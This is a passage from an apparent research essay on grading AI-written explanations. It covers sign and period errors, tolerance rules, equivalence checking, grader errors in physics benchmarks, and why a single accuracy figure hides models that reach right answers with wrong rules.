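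**A flipped sign.** In the simplest population model in the same collection, a population grows at a rate of 0.23x, where x is its current size. With −0.23x, the population dies out. Replacing the constant with a placeholder turns both into ax, since a can be negative. A tiny error can also flip the sign, as when someone measures a true effect of 0.01 as −0.01. Still, if a reader learns only one thing from an explanation, it is usually the direction of the effect, which a flipped sign reverses.

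Suppose a delivery price depends on weight and distance, and an explanation gives distance a coefficient of 0 when the true coefficient is 0.001. The numerical error is negligible, but a coefficient of 0 means that distance doesn't matter, and which quantities matter is part of the definition of a pattern. Mathevon and colleagues make the same distinction, since their measures of structure depend only on which coefficients are nonzero, not on their sizes.

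**A wrong period or modulus.** "Sales peak every 11 months" differs from "Sales peak every 12 months" by one number. Saveliev and colleagues treat such numbers as adjustable in a measure they call term recall, the share of the reference's terms that a formula contains after most numbers are removed. It reduces 0.42 sin(1.01t) to sin(t), which removes the number that sets the period. The argument for counting the period as part of the pattern is that it decides which items belong together. Among the first 12 positions, 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, while 1, 5 and 9 do when divided by 4, so the two groups share only the first position. But a wrong step in an arithmetic series also makes nearly every term wrong, so the number of wrong items can't settle whether the error is in the pattern or only in a number.

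A better reason to count some periods as part of the pattern is that they determine how many parameters the explanation has. For example, o4-mini explained one of the altered number series as gaps that repeat in the order 9, 9, 10, 8. Each gap is a parameter, so shortening the cycle from four gaps to three removes a parameter instead of only changing a value.

If a lender refuses applicants with incomes below 30,000 and an explanation puts the threshold at 35,000, a grader would naturally call this a numerical flaw, since changing one figure corrects it. But a wrong threshold can also leave a rule with no effect. "Refuse applicants with incomes below 0" refuses nobody, so it removes income from the decision just as a zero coefficient would. Some thresholds also have a meaning of their own. A rule about temperatures below 0°C may be a rule about freezing, and someone who moves the threshold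 to 5°C has probably missed the reason for it.

"Every third bead is red" and "every fourth bead is red" seem to differ only in a number. But "each term is the sum of the previous two" and "each term is the sum of the previous three" describe different patterns, because the count determines which earlier terms matter. The first can give 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and the second 1, 1, 2, 4, 7. Grammar doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both kinds of sentence contain a small whole number in an obvious place.

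### Fixing the boundary before grading

Whoever writes the reference can settle these cases by marking each number as open or fixed before anyone reads an explanation, and by listing the values that an open number may take. These marks are needed because no property of the numbers themselves settles all the cases. An explanation then has the right pattern if someone can make it match the unchanged reference by changing only the explanation's open numbers, within the allowed values.

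*RISR* (2026), another equation-discovery study, includes part of this. Its graders may adjust the constants that the program fitted, but not the operators, the powers, any number written into the formula as fixed, or the guards that keep a value within set limits. The rule still needs a list of allowed values, because without one graders could set a constant to zero or reverse its sign.

Some defaults follow from the cases above. Steps, coefficients, thresholds and simple intervals are open, but they may not become zero, change sign or take a value that makes the rule empty. Whole-number exponents are fixed, and an exponent that someone measured is open. A number is fixed if it determines how many other numbers or quantities the rule contains. Here is how that works for a few references:

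| Reference | Open numbers | Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 7 and add 3 | start; step above 0 | Start at 7 and add −3 | wrong |
| Price is 2 × weight + 5 × distance | both coefficients, above 0 | Price is 2 × weight | wrong |
| Sales peak every 12 months | period of at least 2 months | Sales peak every 11 months | numerically flawed |
| Refuse if income is below 30,000 | threshold within applicants' incomes | Refuse if income is below 35,000 | numerically flawed |
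| Refuse if income is below 30,000 | threshold within applicants' incomes | Refuse if income is above 30,000 | wrong |
| Every third bead is red | interval of at least 2 | Every fourth bead is red | numerically flawed |
| Each term is the sum of the previous two | the two starting values | Each term is the sum of the previous three | wrong |

Marking the numbers in advance prevents a grader from calling an exponent a detail in one explanation and the whole point in the next. The marking itself still requires judgement, so two authors could mark the same exponent differently and report different shares of numerical flaws for the same model. If both publish their markings, a reader can see where the difference comes from. An author who is unsure about a number can also grade the explanations both ways and report how much the totals change.

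If the data are available, a grader can also refit the open numbers and look for errors that remain. *From Score to Diagnosis* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to look for faults in a formula's structure.

### Values, trends and magnitudes in chart captions

Most explanations are written in sentences, which a grader can't always turn into equations. Researchers who study chart captions have drawn much the same distinction directly in prose. In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people label the errors in 1,187 captions written by six systems. One of their examples is a chart showing that voter turnout in US midterm elections fell between 1986 and 2014. A caption has a value error if it gives the wrong percentage for one group in one year, a trend error if it says turnout rose, a magnitude error if it describes the gentle fall as sharp, and a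 label error if it names the wrong group as having the highest turnout.

A value error is usually a numerical flaw. A trend error makes the answer wrong because it corresponds to a flipped sign, and a label error does so because it attaches the claim to the wrong thing. Magnitude errors are harder to classify. A word like "sharply" stands in for a number, so if the direction is right, the mistake resembles a wrong coefficient. But the grader can only mark it fairly if the reference specifies how steep a fall must be to count as sharp.

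*VisText* (Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2023) uses similar categories, and its definitions raise two of the boundary problems again. It counts "stable" as a direction alongside "increasing" and "decreasing", so a slope of zero is a separate pattern, as a coefficient of zero is. Its category of stability errors combines the speed of a change (rapid or slow) with its regularity (steady or fluctuating). Graders using the three verdicts should probably separate these, because speed is a matter of degree, while a caption that describes a wildly fluctuating series as a steady decline gets the pattern wrong.

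Tang and colleagues also needed a rule for captions that could contain either of two errors. Suppose a chart shows sales of 40 in 2011 and 45 in 2012, and a caption says that sales in 2012 were 40. Either the year or the value is wrong. They count such cases as identity errors, meaning that the claim is attached to the wrong category or time. This choice is stricter and consistent with the rule that a wrong pattern takes precedence over a wrong number. It also means that a wrong year can be an identity error, even though a year is written in digits.

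The error rates from these studies are now history, since they describe systems from 2023 or earlier. Tang and colleagues examined 375 statements from a small model that they had trained themselves. About 23% had identity errors, 9% direction errors, 3% value errors and 1% stability errors. These figures depend heavily on what the captions mention, because a caption that never says how fast something changed can't get the speed wrong. For a sample of captions, Huang and colleagues therefore divided the sentences with each kind of error by the sentences that made that kind of claim. The results for GPT-4V, then one of the strongest models that could read images, were:

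| Kind of claim | Wrong on VisText charts | Wrong on Pew Research Center charts |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 40% (17 of 42) | 8% (10 of 122) |
| Label | 33% (17 of 51) | 9% (11 of 122) |
| Trend | 21% (11 of 53) | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Magnitude | 24% (4 of 17) | 33% (2 of 6) |

The gap in value errors is probably due to the Pew charts usually printing the figures next to the bars or lines, whereas on the VisText charts the model had to estimate them from the axes. GPT-4V got values wrong about twice as often as trends on the VisText charts. The Pew sample has too few claims about trends and magnitudes for a similar comparison.

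## How far off a number may be

If a bar in a chart is at 42.6% and a model reads it as 43%, few people would call that a mistake. When an explanation has the right pattern, the grader must still decide how close each open number has to be to the reference. The largest difference that still counts as right is the *tolerance*. An explanation with the right pattern but an open number outside the tolerance is numerically flawed.

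### Absolute and relative tolerance

An *absolute* tolerance is a fixed amount. With a tolerance of 0.5, an answer of 3.4 passes when the reference is 3, but 3,000.6 fails when the reference is 3,000, although it is much closer in proportion. A *relative* tolerance limits the error as a share of the reference:

relative error = |answer − reference| / |reference|

The vertical bars mean that the sign of each quantity is ignored. For the series 7, 10, 13, 16, a step of 4 instead of 3 has a relative error of 1/3, or 33%. For the acceleration of a falling object, 9.81 metres per second squared, an answer of 9.8 is off by 0.1% and an answer of 10 by 1.9%.

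*ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 physics problems with numerical answers, allows a relative error of at most 1%. With a reference of 9.81, anything between 9.712 and 9.908 passes. Each question also states the unit and the number of significant figures (digits not counting leading zeros, so 0.0340 has three). Rounding to three significant figures changes a number by at most about 0.5%, so a correct answer rounded that way always passes. Rounding to two can change it by almost 5%, so a correct answer can fail. For example, 1.04 becomes 1.0, which is 3.8% too low.

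A wrong method can also produce a number within the tolerance by luck. For 100 of the problems, Zhang and colleagues generate variants with different numbers and give credit only if the model gets every variant right, which makes passing by luck much less likely.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a tolerance of 5% in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. When they regraded six models' answers to 670 atmospheric science problems at 20%, scores rose by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so few of the wrong answers were near misses. The tolerance could matter more for explanations of noisy data, where a model has to estimate the parameters and near misses are probably common.

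They also wrote 67 problems in which one altered detail makes the usual method wrong. For each, they made sure that the usual method's answer differed from the right one by far more than the tolerance (13% to 880%, median 65%). Before choosing a tolerance, graders of explanations could similarly work out which numbers the most likely wrong patterns would produce.

### Where relative tolerance fails

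Relative tolerance works badly near zero. If the reference is 0.1°C and the answer is 0.2°C, the error is a tenth of a degree, but the relative error is 100%. If the reference is exactly 0, calculating the relative error means dividing by zero. Zhang and colleagues write their rule as |answer − reference| ≤ 0.01 × |reference|, which avoids the division but still accepts only exactly 0 when the reference is 0.

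Ran and colleagues switch to an absolute tolerance of 0.05 when the reference is zero. This tolerance needs a unit, because 0.05 is 5 centimetres if the answer is in metres and 50 metres if it is in kilometres. It also creates an odd jump in the allowed error, because the 5% rule allows only 0.00005 for a reference of 0.001, a thousand times less than for a reference of 0.

A common remedy is to set an absolute and a relative tolerance and apply whichever allows the larger error. With tolerances of 0.01 and 1%, the allowed error is 0.01 for a reference of 0 or 0.5, and 2 for a reference of 200. The absolute tolerance must be small compared with the effects that matter. If the true effect is 0.005, an answer of −0.004 is within 0.01 of it but has the wrong sign. The grader should therefore check the sign, and any other limits on an open number, before applying the tolerance.

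Relative error also depends on how a number is expressed. If an explanation gives a temperature as 0.2°C instead of 0.1°C, the relative error is 100% in Celsius but only 0.04% in kelvin (273.35 instead of 273.25). If sales grow by 1.5% a year and an explanation gives 2%, the rate is off by 33%, but the yearly multipliers, 1.015 and 1.02, differ by only 0.5%. The explanation would fail a 1% rule if it gave the rate and pass if it gave the multiplier, even though both lead to the same 30-year forecast, which is about 16% too high.

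Ran and colleagues convert answers, including temperatures in Celsius and kelvin, to a common unit before grading. If the common unit were the kelvin, a 5% tolerance would accept 34°C when the correct answer is 20°C. The reference should therefore specify the form in which to compare each number.

### Rounding and units

Some graders use a rounding rule instead of a stated tolerance. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) prompts its judge to treat two answers as equal if they agree after rounding to two decimal places, so 2.909 matches 32/11. This is effectively an absolute tolerance, and it has the same weakness with small numbers. For example, 0.004 and 0.001 both round to 0.00, although one is four times the other.

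A prompt in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) compares numbers at the precision of whichever has fewer decimal places. If the reference is 3.14, an answer of 3.14159 passes because it rounds to 3.14. But if the reference is 0.149, an answer of 0.1 also passes, though it is a third too low. A model could improve its score by giving fewer digits, so it seems better for the reference to state how many are needed.

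Both prompts also allow missing units. They accept "16" for "16 km", which is reasonable if the question specified kilometres. Accepting a missing unit is riskier in explanations, because the unit often comes from the model rather than the question. Suppose a delivery price rises by 5 per kilometre, which is about 8.05 per mile. A grader who compared only the numbers would reject "8.05 per mile", which is right, and accept "5 per mile", which is 38% too low, so the grader has to convert the units first. If an explanation gives no unit and the question doesn't make it clear, "incomplete" is probably the fairest label.

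### Grading numerical errors by severity

The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, start from the harm instead. They work at LlamaIndex, which sells software for transcribing documents, and they score such software by how badly each mistake could mislead a reader. Their levels for numerical errors in tables, and the score that each must cost out of 100, are:

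| Severity | Examples | Required loss |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | a wrong digit; 35 read as 3.5; a lost minus sign | at least 10 |
| Major | 55.8% rounded to 56%; a missing unit | at least 5 |
| Minor | 0.60 written as 0.6; 48,215 written as 48215 | 1 to 25 |

A changed unit, such as grams for milligrams, is also a critical error. Harmless differences, such as extra formatting code around a table, must not lower the grade.

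These levels suit transcription, where the job is to copy what is on the page. For a rule that a model inferred from data, 56% in place of 55.8% may be acceptable. Doulcet and colleagues call the levels expert judgement and invite users to set their own. Their policy is also not entirely consistent. Its introduction says that writing 1,250 as 1250 should carry no penalty, but the detailed list counts a lost thousands separator as a minor error. The penalty ranges also overlap, so a scoring method could deduct 20 points for the lost separator and 10 for a wrong digit and still comply.

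The general idea also works well for explanations. A separate severity label could distinguish the faulty fentanyl factor from the slightly wrong pneumonia threshold without changing the verdict on either.

### Partial credit for formulas

When the answer is a formula, there may be no single number to subtract. For *PHYBench*, a set of 500 physics problems with formulas as answers, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measure how much editing would turn the reference answer into the model's. They call the result the expression edit distance score, and a program calculates it in four steps.

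1. Convert both formulas into a form that SymPy, a library for computer algebra, can handle, and simplify them. The program assumes that every variable is positive.
2. Test whether the simplified formulas are equal. If they are, the score is 100.
3. If not, turn each formula into a tree. Each number, variable, function and operation is a node, with the things an operation acts on below it.
4. Count the fewest nodes that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reference's tree into the answer's. Divide this by the number of nodes in the reference's tree to get *r*.

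The score is then:

- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger

In one example, the reference is 2L sin ωt and the answer is 2L sin 2ωt. The reference's tree has a multiplication at the top, with 2, L and the sine below it. Below the sine is another multiplication, with ω and t below that, for a total of seven nodes. The answer adds one node, the extra 2, so r = 1/7, or about 0.14, and the score is about 46. The score depends on how the program builds the tree. If each multiplication could join only two factors, the reference would have eight nodes and the change would take two edits, for a score of 35.

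Adding or removing a connected part with x nodes, where x is more than 5, counts as 5 + 0.6(x − 5) edits instead of x, so a part with ten nodes counts as 8. Qiu and colleagues introduced this reduction because a whole term in a physics formula often stands for one physical effect, and a model that forgets the effect has made a single mistake, however many nodes the term has.

They justify partial credit by contrasting two wrong answers to a problem in electromagnetism. The correct formula contains the factor 4mQ. An answer with 2mQ has a *coefficient error*, which they regard as a minor slip in calculation. Another answer, πQq/(n₁n₂a), has a *structural error* because it lacks the mass m and the square root in the correct formula. They take this as a sign of fundamental misunderstanding. The distinction is close to the one between numerically flawed and wrong explanations.

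The score doesn't reliably separate the two, however. Here are some answers scored by hand against the reference 2x + 5, whose tree has five nodes:

| Answer | Edits | r | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 7 | replace 5 | 0.2 | 40 | numerically flawed |
| 2x + 500 | replace 5 | 0.2 | 40 | numerically flawed |
| 2y + 5 | replace x | 0.2 | 40 | wrong |
| 2x² + 5 | insert a power and its exponent | 0.4 | 20 | wrong |

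Replacing a number counts the same as replacing a variable, and an error of 2 counts the same as an error of 495. The score also depends on the formula's length. One wrong coefficient in a formula with 50 nodes gives an r of 0.02 and a score of 58. Doulcet and colleagues deal with a similar problem, a wrong digit on a long page, by capping the score and lowering the cap with each serious error. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all nodes equally and doesn't check units.

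The score is more useful for comparing models than for assigning a verdict. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems scored this way distinguish models about as well as 1,500 marked only right or wrong, because wrong answers can receive different scores. Verdicts are better assigned by comparing the formulas after replacing their constants with placeholders.

### Correct answers that graders reject

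All of these methods depend on the grader recognising a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that graders often fail to do this. Physicists, most of them at Yale University, reviewed questions from six physics benchmarks and sorted the apparent errors into *model errors*, where the model's answer is wrong; *grader errors*, where the answer is right but the grader rejects it; and *benchmark errors*, where the question or the reference is faulty.

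One PHYBench problem has three identical balls on a smooth surface with a rope around them and a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P, and the model must find the tension in the rope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference, but the grader gave it zero. The equality test in step 2 should have found the two answers equal. A conversion failure may be the cause, since the grader also gives zero whenever it can't process a formula.

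For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked at every question that the original grader had rejected in a separate run of GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Benchmark | Rejected | Grader error | Benchmark error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 95 | 143 | 12 |

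Grader errors were more common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules, than on UGPhysics, which also uses a language model as a judge. The reviewers couldn't count grader errors on the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, because the original grades for individual questions weren't available.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. Ansari and colleagues had also removed the 13 faulty questions from the original 100, but that explains little of the rise. Even if every answer that originally passed was to one of the remaining 87 questions, the old score on those would have been only 26.5/87, or about 30%. The other 60 points or so came from the new procedure, which used a different prompt for the answers and a language-model judge instead of the edit-distance program.

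Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on the cause for 71% of them. A third person settled the disagreements. But in 34 of the 56 disagreements, the choice was between a grader error and a benchmark error, so neither reviewer blamed the model. A more serious limit is that the reviewers checked only rejected answers in these four benchmarks, so they could not have found wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

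Several of the cases would have confused a grader using the three verdicts. In a question about the force between the ends of a polymer, the model's formula had a minus sign that the reference lacked. A flipped sign normally makes an explanation wrong, but here the minus only meant the force was attractive, which was already given in the question. Ran and colleagues handle such cases by listing several accepted values for one answer.

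In another question, two common ways of defining a quantity gave energies that differed by a factor of four, and the question didn't specify which to use. A grader with one reference would have seen a large numerical flaw in an answer that used the other definition. A third reference contained an arithmetic mistake at the end and gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The model had found the correct value, 2 − √2.

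### Checking equivalence first

The answer P/(3√6) equals the reference answer √6P/18, but a grader who compared only the numbers as written would see a 3 in place of an 18 and might call the answer numerically flawed. The grader therefore has to check for equivalence first and classify a difference only if the answers are not equivalent.

The simplest check is to compare text after tidying up the notation. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for one set of mathematics problems, and also compares the answers numerically when both are plain decimals. The fraction ½ therefore doesn't match 0.5, and the paper warns that its strict rule may mislabel equivalent answers. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) also starts by comparing tidied text. If the texts differ, a program compares the answers as numbers, with a tolerance of 0.000001. If that isn't possible, it subtracts one expression from the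 other and tries to simplify the difference to zero.

Some expressions take very long to simplify, so the program stops after five seconds. If 10,000 answers all ran to the limit, they would take about 14 hours on one processor, though most should need only the quicker checks. When time runs out, the grader should record "not settled", because failing to prove that two answers are equal doesn't show that they differ. For uncertain cases, the prompt in *CoSineVerifier* suggests a faster alternative, evaluating both expressions at several points. One point is enough for the rope problem, where both formulas give √6, or about 2.449, at P = 18, but other formulas need more.

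Another way to save effort is to restrict the questions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that some benchmarks include only problems whose answers a program can easily compare, which narrows what they can test. The paper instead uses a language model to compare final answers and reports results nearly identical to those of human graders. The prompt for a similar judge in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives √2/2 and 1/√2 as an example of equal answers, the same kind of rewriting that PHYBench's grader missed.

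A judge costs more per answer than a simple program and can also make mistakes. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) limits the expense by sending a judge only the answers that a program has rejected. This recovers correct answers in unusual forms, but it can only raise the score, because nobody rechecks the answers that the program accepted. Sending the judge a random sample of accepted answers as well would cost little and show how often the program accepts wrong ones.

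## What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose three models each write 100 explanations, and a reliable grader gives every one a verdict:

| Model | Fully correct | Numerically flawed | Wrong | Accuracy | Score with half credit for flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 77.5 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 62.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 77.5 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but correcting every wrong number would give 95 right explanations from A and only 65 from B.

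Half credit separates A from B but gives A the same score as C, which has fewer fully correct explanations and no wrong ones. The tie depends on the amount of credit. If a numerical flaw earns a quarter of a point, A leads C by 68.75 to 66.25, and if it earns three quarters, C leads by 88.75 to 86.25. Publishing the three counts, plus the numbers of incomplete and missing explanations, is better because readers can then apply their own weights.

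If five out of 100 explanations are wrong, the true rate of wrong explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Some apparent failures may also be grading errors, as Ansari and colleagues found in physics.

Many studies grade only the final answer, which says even less about the explanation.

### Right grids, wrong rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, graded answers and explanations separately on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC. These work like the ARC puzzles, but each focuses on one simple idea, such as "inside and outside". The model had to write the rule in words as well as produce the new grid. A grid counted as right only if every cell matched the solution. The researchers then labelled the written rules by hand:

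- **Correct-intended:** the rule works on the examples and captures the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- **Correct-unintended:** the rule works on the examples but relies on something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't work on the examples.

The intended rule in one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This happened to fit the examples, so it was classed as correct-unintended, although the resulting grid was wrong. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, didn't fit the examples.

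The text version of each puzzle replaces colours with the digits 0 to 9. The digits are assigned arbitrarily, but models often used their numerical values. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule took the least frequent digits, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer, so accuracy alone can't distinguish Claude's rule from "take the middle one".

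The published percentages give these counts for o3 at medium reasoning effort with access to Python:

| Input and result | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, right grid | 264 | 76 | 23 | 0 | 363 |
| Text, wrong grid | 11 | 61 | 42 | 3 | 117 |
| Images, right grid | 98 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 140 |
| Images, wrong grid | 94 | 62 | 156 | 28 | 340 |

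With text input, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% people got in an earlier study. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 99 of its 363 correct grids, or about 27%. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models find the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The gap was wider for Gemini, at 23.5% against 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could describe a transformation correctly and still produce the wrong grid.

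Accuracy can also exaggerate the difference between two models. With text, o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of puzzles and Claude for 55.0%, but they stated the intended rule about equally often, o3 for 275 puzzles and Claude for 276. Formatting explains part of Claude's lower accuracy, which rises to 59.2% when grids in other layouts are accepted. In most of the other cases where Claude stated the intended rule but gave the wrong grid, it presumably made a mistake in applying the rule.

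Testing on more grids exposes some unintended rules but not others. In one puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a line at the top and a line on the right, so a rule that chose between them for a bad reason would still be right about half the time. Ten test grids would almost certainly expose it. But in another puzzle, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack by finding the colour that filled the least of its bounding box, which worked on all the test grids. Only a grid designed so that some other shape filled the least of its bounding box would expose that rule.

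These labels don't correspond exactly to the three verdicts. Correct-intended is close to fully correct, and correct-unintended covers alternative rules, which are best reported separately. No label covers numerical flaws. A rule that moved a shape two cells instead of three would fail on the examples and count as incorrect, so the study can't show how many of the incorrect rules had only a wrong number.

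### How solid the comparison with people is

The 7% figure for people rests on incomplete data. The earlier study collected rules only from people who had produced the right grid, and Beger and colleagues couldn't classify 18.8% of these cases because the rule was missing or unclear. Of the rest, 8.9% were unintended or incorrect. If every unclassified case had also involved an unintended or incorrect rule, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true difference could be noticeably smaller than 20 percentage points.

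People saw the puzzles as images, so they had no digits to exploit. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw the text version. But the digits probably aren't the whole explanation, because 30% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule even when it saw images.

Some separate evidence suggests that models rely on the digits. Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "?" and "&" in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC benchmark. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the model has adapted too closely to the usual format. The test was preliminary, and it doesn't show which rules the model used in either format.

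The labels involve judgement. In the main study, one researcher labelled each rule and a second reviewed the label. To measure reliability, four annotators independently labelled 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. This disagreement is substantial, but it could explain the gap between people and o3 only if the annotators were consistently more lenient towards rules written by people. Such a bias might have been hard to prevent, because the wording could have hinted at who wrote a rule. People more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models more often wrote about cells, rows and values.

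Repeating the experiment also changed many individual labels. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, and its rule for a puzzle received the same label every time in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare. Some of that variation may come from the annotators. The overall share of each label changed much less, so these shares are a better guide to a model than a single label is to how it handles a particular puzzle.

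The researchers also checked whether each written rule matched the grid the model had produced. It did in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess, including those with wrong grids. This is good evidence that the models weren't attaching unrelated rules to their answers, though a matching rule could still have played no part in producing the grid. The check was apparently lenient about slips in reading or drawing, since with images, 97.4% of o3's rules were judged to match its grids even though 94 of its wrong grids came with the intended rule.

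### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 86.7% of the original ConceptARC grids right but only 63.5% on a new set of 1,600 puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles no harder than the originals. They suspect that some models had seen the originals in training, because those have been public since 2023.

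Each new puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. An accuracy of 63.5% could mean that a model solves all ten grids in 63.5% of the puzzles and none in the others, or that it solves about six in every puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B's results fell between these extremes:

| Test grids solved | Share of puzzles |
|---|---|
| All ten | 23.2% |
| Some but not all | 70.0% |
| None | 6.8% |

If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have a reliable method for some puzzles and an unreliable one for most. Faulty puzzles probably don't explain this, because a second check found that only four of the 1,600 were invalid, and the researchers revised those.

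Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask the model for written rules. When it solved seven grids out of ten, it may have found the right rule but made mistakes applying it, or it may have found a rule that works only some of the time. More test grids show how consistent the model is, but a grader would still have to read the rule to tell these cases apart.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did ask for rules, in the form of Python programs. They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ran each model twice, mostly at low reasoning effort:

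| Model | Right grid | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% |

Claude led Kimi by 24 points on grids but by only about 2 on rules, which is within the margin of error. Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on grids but 12 points apart on rules.

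The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a model needed only one right grid, while its program had to work on about 300 cases. That makes the rule test harder for every model, so it doesn't explain why the ranking changes. Bad code doesn't explain much either, since 84% of the failed programs ran and returned at least one wrong grid. Kimi's programs crashed more often than Claude's or GPT-5.4's, so its score may slightly understate how often it found the rule.

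A model can also write the right rule and then not follow it. The same study asked models other questions about each puzzle, such as whether a new pair of grids obeyed the rule. Sometimes a model's program passed the original examples but the model answered one of these questions wrong. In those cases, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time, so most of these mistakes contradicted a rule the model had stated correctly.

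### Right answers and right reasoning in economics

In Akimitsu's economics exam, the accuracy of final answers was a much better guide to the explanations. Besides the original problems, the models received versions with a red herring, an irrelevant passage that sounded relevant but left the answer and the solution unchanged. Each model attempted every version five times. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the results were:

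| | Original problem | With red herring | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% | 13.1 |
| Reasoning matches the reference | 57.9% | 45.9% | 12.0 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% | 1.3 |

The rates of correct answers and correct reasoning fell by nearly the same amount, so either figure alone would have shown the decline. Coherence barely changed, because the models reasoned incorrectly more often when given the irrelevant passage, but their answers usually still followed from their reasoning.

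Missing explanations may account for the remaining gap between right answers and right reasoning. About 7% of the responses contained no explanation, and Akimitsu counted these as failed reasoning. Among the responses with an explanation, the reasoning was right in 62.1% of those to the original problems and 49.7% of those to the problems with the red herring, almost the same as the shares of right answers among all responses.

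Matching totals don't prove that the same responses passed both tests. If 10% of responses had the right answer with bad reasoning and another 10% had the wrong answer with good reasoning, the totals would still match. To rule this out, a study has to publish a table like the one for o3 above, with right and wrong answers in the rows and the verdicts on the explanations in the columns. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* found that most correct answers from small models could rest on flawed reasoning, which makes this a practical concern.

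The judge may also have made the two figures look closer than they were. It graded the answer and the reasoning together and was given the correct answer, so a wrong answer may have led it to grade the reasoning more harshly. The close agreement between Akimitsu's two judges doesn't show whether this happened, because it covered only final answers.

The mark for reasoning is itself a single yes or no, so it doesn't separate an arithmetic slip from the wrong economic model. Other researchers do make this kind of distinction. Shrestha and colleagues reported logical and arithmetic errors separately on altered word problems, and *PhysElite* (2026), a study of physics olympiad problems, uses six types of error. One type, numerical mistakes, covers wrong arithmetic, substitution or unit conversion after a correct set-up, and another covers the use of the wrong physical law. These two fit "numerically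 flawed" and "wrong" well, but a third type combines sign errors, faulty algebra and wrong formulas, so a grader would have to recheck those cases before giving a verdict.

### When one figure is enough

Accuracy is enough if every explanation that isn't fully correct will be discarded. For example, a program that publishes only verified rules can't use one that is nearly right. Accuracy also works when the reference contains no open numbers, as in "remove the top and bottom objects", because numerical flaws can't occur. And if 98 of 100 explanations are fully correct, it hardly matters how the other two are classified, unless one of them could do serious harm.

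A weighted score is reasonable when we know how much work or harm each type of error causes. Suppose an editor needs one minute to correct a number and ten to replace a wrong pattern. Repairing the explanations in the first table would take 85 minutes for A, 355 for B and 45 for C, so C is the best choice despite having the lowest accuracy. If nobody checks the explanations, numerical flaws could do more harm than wrong patterns, because readers may act on a plausible rule with a wrong number but ignore an obviously wrong rule. With a penalty of ten for each numerical flaw and one for each wrong pattern, the totals would be 355 for A, 85 for B and 450 for C, making B the best choice.

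Accuracy alone can be a badly misleading measure of a model's progress. A developer who turned B into A would replace 30 wrong patterns with right ones that still needed a number corrected, but accuracy would stay at 60%.

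## Writing a rubric that scores pattern and number separately

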